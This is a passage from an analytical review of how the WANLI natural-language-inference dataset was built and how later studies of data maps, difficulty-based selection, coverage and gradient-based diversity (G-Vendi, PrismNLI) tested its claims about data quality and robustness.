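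Each premise in MultiNLI appears with all three labels, so it provides no clue to the correct one. For WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every pair, and these premises do contain clues. A classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9%. Individual words also correlate with labels. "No" and "not" do so in both datasets, and in WANLI so do words with no obvious connection to a label, such as "second" and "was". Liu and colleagues suspect that the different prompts for each label caused these patterns.

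Places in the United States make up 46% of location mentions in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of skew.

Language models can produce far worse artifacts when nobody controls their output. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT classifiers given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on these datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, but its hypotheses were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, usually in pairs labeled as contradictions.

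Using a language model to write the examples therefore doesn't guarantee a low score like WANLI's. One likely reason for WANLI's score is that GPT-3 saw a different group of examples for each seed, while Proebsting and Poliak used the same instructions throughout. Filtering and human labels may also have helped. The two studies used different classifiers and models, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

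### Too few contradictions

Workers labelled only 15% of WANLI as contradictions, although Liu and colleagues had balanced the labels both when choosing seeds and when filtering. If about a third of the reviewed pairs were meant to be contradictions, workers must have given fewer than half of those that label. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortage to GPT-3's training data, which is mostly coherent text where a sentence rarely contradicts the one before it. If they had kept each seed's label instead of having workers assign new ones, a large share of the dataset would have been mislabelled.

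### When workers disagree

The two workers sometimes chose different labels. In one example, the premise is that violent crime "has dropped by almost half since 1991", and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. The label should be entailment if "almost half" means less than half, and contradiction if it means roughly half.

To see whether a third opinion would help when two annotators disagreed, two of the authors independently labelled 80 such pairs. They agreed on only 49%, and in 12% of cases the four judgements included all three labels. Liu and colleagues concluded that many of the disagreements reflected real ambiguity, so they didn't pay for a third label and kept the pairs in the dataset with one label each. A model can therefore be marked wrong on the test set for a defensible answer, which may partly explain why even the WANLI-trained model scores only 75% there.

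Disagreement among experts could also mean that the guidelines were unclear. A follow-up paper, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tested the ambiguity explanation more directly by building AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. Most of the pairs were generated from groups of WANLI examples in which two workers had labeled the seed example differently. Linguistics students gave each pair every label that a reasonable reading would support, and rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each reading.

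In one pair, the premise is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the hypothesis is that the cat was not hit. Seven of nine workers chose neutral and two chose contradiction. When the premise began "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral, and when it began "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose contradiction. Rewording the ambiguous examples this way raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ambiguous wording can account for most of the disagreement on a pair. But linguists had picked these pairs because they were ambiguous, so we can't infer from them how much of the disagreement across WANLI comes from ambiguity.

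Language models were much worse than people at handling such sentences. GPT-4, the best model tested, was asked to write out the possible readings and label each one. Workers judged its answers correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the dataset's own answers. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, accepting both that the sentence could have either meaning and that each was the only possible meaning. These results date from early 2023, and today's models are far stronger.

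A model trained on WANLI's double labels learned something about ambiguity from disagreements that a single-label dataset treats as noise. The model, a RoBERTa-large trained to predict the full set of plausible labels, got the set exactly right for 43.6% of AmbiEnt, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

### Which part of the method worked?

Liu and colleagues did not run ablations, which repeat a method with one part removed or changed. They explain that each variation would have required another large dataset with its own human labels. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the ambiguous seeds, GPT-3's writing, the filter or the workers.

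This matters most for the link with *Dataset Cartography*, because random seeds might have worked nearly as well if most of the benefit came from fresh sentences and carefully trained workers. Liu and colleagues show that WANLI's data map has much more high-variability data than MultiNLI's, which is mostly easy to learn. The method was meant to produce this difference, but disputed labels could also raise variability, and the maps don't show that the difference caused the better scores. A direct test would give GPT-3 randomly chosen seeds and have the same workers label the results under the same guidelines. For a dataset of WANLI's size, paying the workers would cost roughly another $28,500.

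## Have the claims about data quality and robustness held up?

Liu and colleagues could not afford to build a second version of WANLI, but they tested the idea behind it more cheaply in an appendix to their paper. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large only on 103,000 high-variability examples from MultiNLI, to match WANLI in size, and compared the result with fine-tuning on 103,000 random MultiNLI examples. The paper reports two sets of scores for WANLI, and those below are from the second set, which appears alongside these results.

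| Test | Full MultiNLI | Random subset | Ambiguous subset | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 68.47 | 64.67 | 65.03 | 72.55 |
| HANS | 78.08 | 71.15 | 74.93 | 89.40 |
| QNLI | 52.69 | 59.15 | 54.42 | 76.81 |
| Winograd NLI | 56.09 | 52.97 | 62.32 | 65.15 |
| NQ-NLI | 62.34 | 62.14 | 62.14 | 64.03 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.37 | 28.99 | 32.68 | 41.12 |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.29 | 69.08 | 67.42 | 70.63 |
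| BIG-Bench | 64.68 | 56.76 | 68.77 | 75.40 |
| Average | 60.4 | 58.1 | 61.0 | 69.4 |

Training on the ambiguous subset gave higher scores than training on the random one on five of the eight tests and the same score on a sixth. Compared with training on the full dataset, it gave higher scores on four tests and lower scores on the other four. So a quarter of MultiNLI, chosen by variability, was about as good as all of it. That is a useful result, but weaker than the claim that the smaller set makes a more robust model.

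The averages also help explain where WANLI's advantage comes from, which its missing ablations left unclear. WANLI beat the random subset by 11.3 points on average, while ambiguous examples chosen from MultiNLI beat it by only 2.9. Most of WANLI's advantage must therefore come from something selection alone can't provide, such as the new sentences or the workers' labels. Ambiguous seeds may still have helped GPT-3 write better examples, but this experiment doesn't test that.

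Liu and colleagues also tried a subset of the same size chosen by AFLite, the older filtering algorithm, and it averaged 60.1. They write that WANLI beat all these subsets on every test, but on NQ-NLI the AFLite subset scored 64.28%, slightly above WANLI.

### A gain that became a loss

The Diagnostics result conflicts with the 2020 paper, in which Swayamdipta and colleagues reported 66.9% for the ambiguous third of MultiNLI, 65.0% for the full dataset and 64.6% for a random third. Two years later, the ambiguous subset scored more than three points below the full dataset.

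Several differences could explain this. The 2020 subset was larger, at about 131,000 examples. The 2020 scores are also the best of three runs, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) tuned separately for each subset. Liu and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and give a single score. They also updated the model after every 32 examples rather than every 96, so their full-data model took three times as many steps.

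The random subsets scored almost the same in both papers. The full-data baseline changed the most, rising from 65.0% to 68.47%. The 2020 baseline may have been undertrained, in which case part of the original gain came from comparing against a weak baseline. Nobody has rerun the two experiments under the same settings, so this remains a guess.

An early replication outside language inference found no benefit either. Wenderoth (2024), in *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 182,822 medical exam questions and then on an ambiguous third and a random third of them. The model trained on the ambiguous third scored 33.0% in-distribution, and the one trained on the random third scored 33.4%. On 59 questions from a British exam for general practitioners, they got 13 and 12 right, respectively, both worse than guessing. Wenderoth also read the 100 hardest-to-learn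 questions and found no wrong labels, though official exam questions probably have few.

The comparison settles little because it used only one run and 59 outside questions. The training record shows that by the last epoch the model answered 87.7% of its training questions correctly but only about 36% of new ones. It had memorized the answers without learning much medicine, so its data map mostly recorded which questions took longest to memorize. A map can identify useful examples only if the model can learn the task.

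### Random selection with larger models

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether selecting difficult examples also works for current language models, which write out their answers rather than picking one of a few labels as RoBERTa does. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions (Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA), keeping between 1% and 75% of the training data each time.

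They compared random selection with five measures of difficulty:

- low confidence
- high variability
- high perplexity, which means that the model finds the text improbable
- variance of gradients, or how much an example's gradients change during training
- pointwise V-usable information, which Choi and Swayamdipta developed with Kawin Ethayarajh in 2022, and which is low when seeing the question barely helps a model to predict the answer

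An answer can be several tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so Pandia and colleagues defined its probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. They then computed confidence and variability as before, but over only three epochs, so each variability score is the spread of three numbers.

No difficulty score reliably beat random selection across all three datasets. Random selection was often the best method, and it was rarely far behind when it wasn't. Variability did consistently well on Social IQa with both models, and variance of gradients was the best difficulty score on the other two datasets.

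Pandia and colleagues suspected that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the dataset and leave the rest uncovered. To measure this, they took the model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal representation of each example as a list of numbers. They grouped similar lists into clusters, then compared the share of the full dataset in each cluster, P, with the share of the selected subset, Q. The measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

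$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M_j=\tfrac12(P_j+Q_j).$$

The divergence is zero when a subset has the same share of its examples in each cluster as the full dataset. If the full dataset falls evenly into two clusters, for example, a subset with 90% of its examples in the first cluster has a divergence of about 0.10. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many clusterings.

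Random subsets had the lowest divergence throughout, as expected. Across selection methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from -0.71 to -0.90 for the six model-dataset pairs. These figures probably overstate the importance of coverage, because they pool subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data resembles the full dataset more closely than one with 1%, and it also trains a better model, so size alone would produce a negative correlation. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation.

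They also tried selecting for coverage directly, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and drawing one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection. Choosing the highest-perplexity example from each cluster, which should combine coverage with difficulty, did no better.

For all three question sets, the test questions came from the same set as the training questions, so these results are in-distribution and don't directly contradict a claim about robustness. They do conflict with a secondary finding from 2020, that training on the ambiguous third of WinoGrande also gave higher in-distribution accuracy than training on a random third (78.7% versus 73.3%).

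A further experiment comes closer to testing robustness. Pandia and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, a varied collection of instructions and answers, and tested it on three separate benchmarks: MMLU (exam-style questions), BBH (reasoning problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Share of Tülu 3 sample | Method | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
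| 1% | Variability | 61.6 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1% | Random | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| 1% | Coverage | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| 5% | Variability | 61.8 | 49.7 | 31.5 |
| 5% | Random | 61.2 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| 5% | Coverage | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| 25% | Variability | 61.9 | 47.9 | 30.6 |
| 25% | Random | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| 25% | Coverage | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| 100% | – | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

On Tülu 3, the coverage method had the top score in 10 of the 15 comparisons, although the abstract states that it outperformed all the others. The comparisons also included subsets of 10% and 15%. Selecting by variability beat random selection at most sizes on MMLU, by less than a point, and lost at most sizes on HumanEval. Its score on BBH collapsed with 500 examples, which resembles the 2020 experiments, where models failed to train at all on small subsets of only ambiguous examples. No subset scored close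 to the full sample on HumanEval, so more data was clearly better on that benchmark.

### Rewarding confidence as well as variability

A month earlier, another group had reported clear gains from data maps with models of similar size. Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*, wanted to fine-tune a model for medicine, law or finance when experts can afford to answer only some of the available questions. They gave each example the score

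$$0.5\,\tilde C_i+0.5\,\tilde V_i-0.2\bigl(|\tilde C_i-C_{\text{med}}|+|\tilde V_i-V_{\text{med}}|\bigr),$$

where the first two terms are confidence and variability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the last term is a penalty for being far from the median of either.

The penalty is mild with these weights, although Qin and colleagues present it as a way to exclude extreme examples. Above the median, an extra 0.1 of confidence adds 0.05 to the score and the penalty subtracts 0.02, so the score still rises. The same is true of variability. The formula mainly favours examples with both high confidence and high variability, which the model learned, but not immediately. Mislabelled examples tend to have low confidence and so score badly.

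The method starts with a small random set of expert-answered questions. Qin and colleagues train the language model on this set and compute each question's confidence and variability. They then train a small second model to predict both numbers from the language model's internal state after it reads a question, so the prediction doesn't require an answer. Experts answer the questions with the highest predicted scores, and the cycle repeats until they have answered 20% or 30% of the pool. Qin and colleagues then compute the actual scores for these questions and keep the best half for training.

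| Field | Share used for training | Full data | Random selection | Hidden Cartographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15% | 53.10 | 48.63 | 51.54 |
| Law | 10% | 34.20 | 35.43 | 44.65 |
| Finance | 15% | 58.64 | 74.56 | 77.86 |

These are average accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. The gain in law comes almost entirely from one of three tests, on which the method scored 66.76% and random selection 41.76%. On another test, the two tied. In finance, training on a random 15% of the data beat training on all of it by 16 points, so something evidently went wrong with the full-data training, and beating it is weak evidence for the method. The gains over random selection are better evidence, and they were larger than the variation between runs.

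In one ablation, Qin and colleagues tested the data map on its own. They had a random 30% of the medical questions answered, then used only the map's score to choose half of them. Accuracy was 51.02%, which is 2.4 points above random selection and half a point below the complete method, so most of the medical gain came from the map.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they selected examples differently. Pandia and colleagues chose examples with either the lowest confidence or the highest variability, while the Hidden Cartographer score is higher for examples with high confidence. A data map can therefore contain useful information even if picking the hardest examples is a poor way to use it. However, neither group tried the other's method, and the legal test questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so they don't measure robustness.

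### Asking a model for ambiguous examples

WANLI depended on a language model's ability to produce more examples of a useful kind. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, asked whether prompts can control where generated examples fall on a data map. They used open models from the Qwen, Llama, Olmo and Gemma families to generate data for four tasks: rating sentiment, identifying emotions, tagging parts of speech and analysing grammatical structure.

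They wrote four kinds of prompt. The first only described the task, and the second added two human-written examples. The third showed two examples from each region of the human dataset's map, and the fourth also asked for ambiguous examples. Confidence and variability shifted somewhat between prompts, but in no consistent direction, and even asking for ambiguous examples did not reliably produce them.

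This procedure differs from WANLI's. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 imitate groups of similar examples, without asking it for ambiguity, and then filtered the output by estimated variability. Lago and colleagues filtered out near-duplicates but did not filter for ambiguity. They also used a map made with BERT to choose the examples in their prompts, then judged the results mainly with RoBERTa, whose map may differ. Their result gives a reason to think WANLI's filter mattered, but it doesn't show that copying patterns fails.

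Selection also worked differently on generated data. Lago and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of each dataset. Even the highest-confidence third produced a good model when the data was human-written, but it usually produced a poor one when the data was generated. The hardest generated examples also usually did poorly, and the most dependable third of the generated data was the one that the model had most often classified correctly during training.

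Wrong labels may be part of the reason. The language models labelled their own examples, and models trained on all the generated sentiment data scored between 38% and 43% on the human test set, compared with 58% for one trained on human data. Keeping only examples that another model repeatedly gets right would remove many labelling mistakes. WANLI's workers removed such mistakes by hand, which made it safer to keep the difficult examples.

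### Diversity as a measure of quality

Choi's later work moved from difficulty towards diversity. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), with Choi again as last author, used WANLI as the starting point for a study of what makes generated data useful. The paper introduced G-Vendi, a diversity score that treats two examples as similar if they would change a model in similar ways.

The calculation has four steps:

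1. A small language model with 0.5 billion parameters processes each example, and Jung and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss. They scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. A random projection shortens each gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
3. For N examples, they form a table K whose entry for examples i and j is the product of the two gradients divided by N. The product is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
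4. They compute the eigenvalues of K, which add up to 1 and give the share of the variation that lies along each independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{G-Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The score can be read as the effective number of different examples. If four examples form two pairs, with identical vectors within each pair and perpendicular vectors across pairs, two eigenvalues are 1/2 and the others are 0, so the score is 2. WANLI's search for similar examples had a related basis, but Liu and colleagues used it to find more examples of one pattern, whereas G-Vendi gives a higher score to a dataset with many patterns.

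To test the score, Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to generate 1.5 million NLI examples, prompting it each time with five random WANLI examples. They drew subsets of 10,000 and 50,000 examples, chosen to differ in diversity, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large (a successor to BERT) on each, and tested it on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks. The rank correlation between G-Vendi and accuracy was 0.89. A similar score that used ordinary text representations instead of gradients already reached 0.84, while average perplexity, a measure of difficulty, reached 0.60.

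In parallel experiments on mathematics, a diverse set of 10,000 problems often beat a less diverse set of 100,000 on out-of-distribution tests, though size mattered more on in-distribution tests. This supports the idea that a smaller, better-chosen dataset can make a model more robust, though here the data were chosen for diversity. Jung and colleagues caution that the correlation holds only when the datasets are of similar quality, so G-Vendi can't rank datasets from unrelated sources.

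Diversity in this sense differs from coverage. A random subset has nearly perfect coverage because it keeps the original proportions, including any heavy repetition of common patterns, while a diverse subset has more of the rare patterns. Keeping the proportions should help most when the test data has the same proportions, which may be why random selection did so well in the in-distribution experiments.

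### PrismNLI and the case for human workers

Jung and colleagues then built a larger dataset, PrismNLI, by adding the kinds of examples that were scarce in WANLI. They grouped the existing examples by gradient, had Qwen2.5-72B write new ones, and kept only those that fell into the half of the groups with the fewest examples. Repeating this gradually filled the gaps. They sampled two machine answers for each new example and kept it only if the answers agreed, instead of paying workers to check labels. They also removed examples that resembled test items, which left 515,000.

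| Training data for DeBERTa-v3-large | Examples | HANS | Diagnostics | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.47 | 81.88 | 61.47 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.25 | 83.68 | 65.70 |
| WANLI, MultiNLI and SNLI | 943,000 | 80.18 | 83.77 | 66.18 |
| PrismNLI | 515,000 | 92.44 | 86.13 | 74.28 |

Training on WANLI gave better results than training on MultiNLI on all eight tests, as it had with RoBERTa and T5, so WANLI's main result holds for a third kind of model. But the claim that adding older data to WANLI makes results worse did not hold. Training on the mixture gave better results than training on WANLI alone on six of the eight tests, although the score on HANS fell by nine points.

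PrismNLI beat WANLI on every test. It is also five times as large, and a much stronger language model wrote it, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from diversity. For mathematics, Jung and colleagues did compare their method with plain generation, which stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples while theirs kept improving. They concluded that "strategic diversification may offer greater gains than costly, manual data curation".

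Three years earlier, Liu and colleagues had warned against fully automating data creation, partly because removing people might limit a dataset to phenomena the language model could already handle. PrismNLI weakens that argument, at least where the goal is to train a small model. DeBERTa-v3-large is far smaller than Qwen2.5-72B and can learn a great deal from examples well within the larger model's abilities. The limit would matter more when trying to improve the strongest models with their own output. PrismNLI also relied partly on human work, because its seed examples came from WANLI, where workers had chosen every label.

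Their other reason was that language models can produce toxic or subtly biased text, which WANLI's workers could discard. Higher accuracy on inference tests does not resolve that concern. If two machine answers agree on the label of an offensive sentence, a filter that checks only for agreement will keep it.
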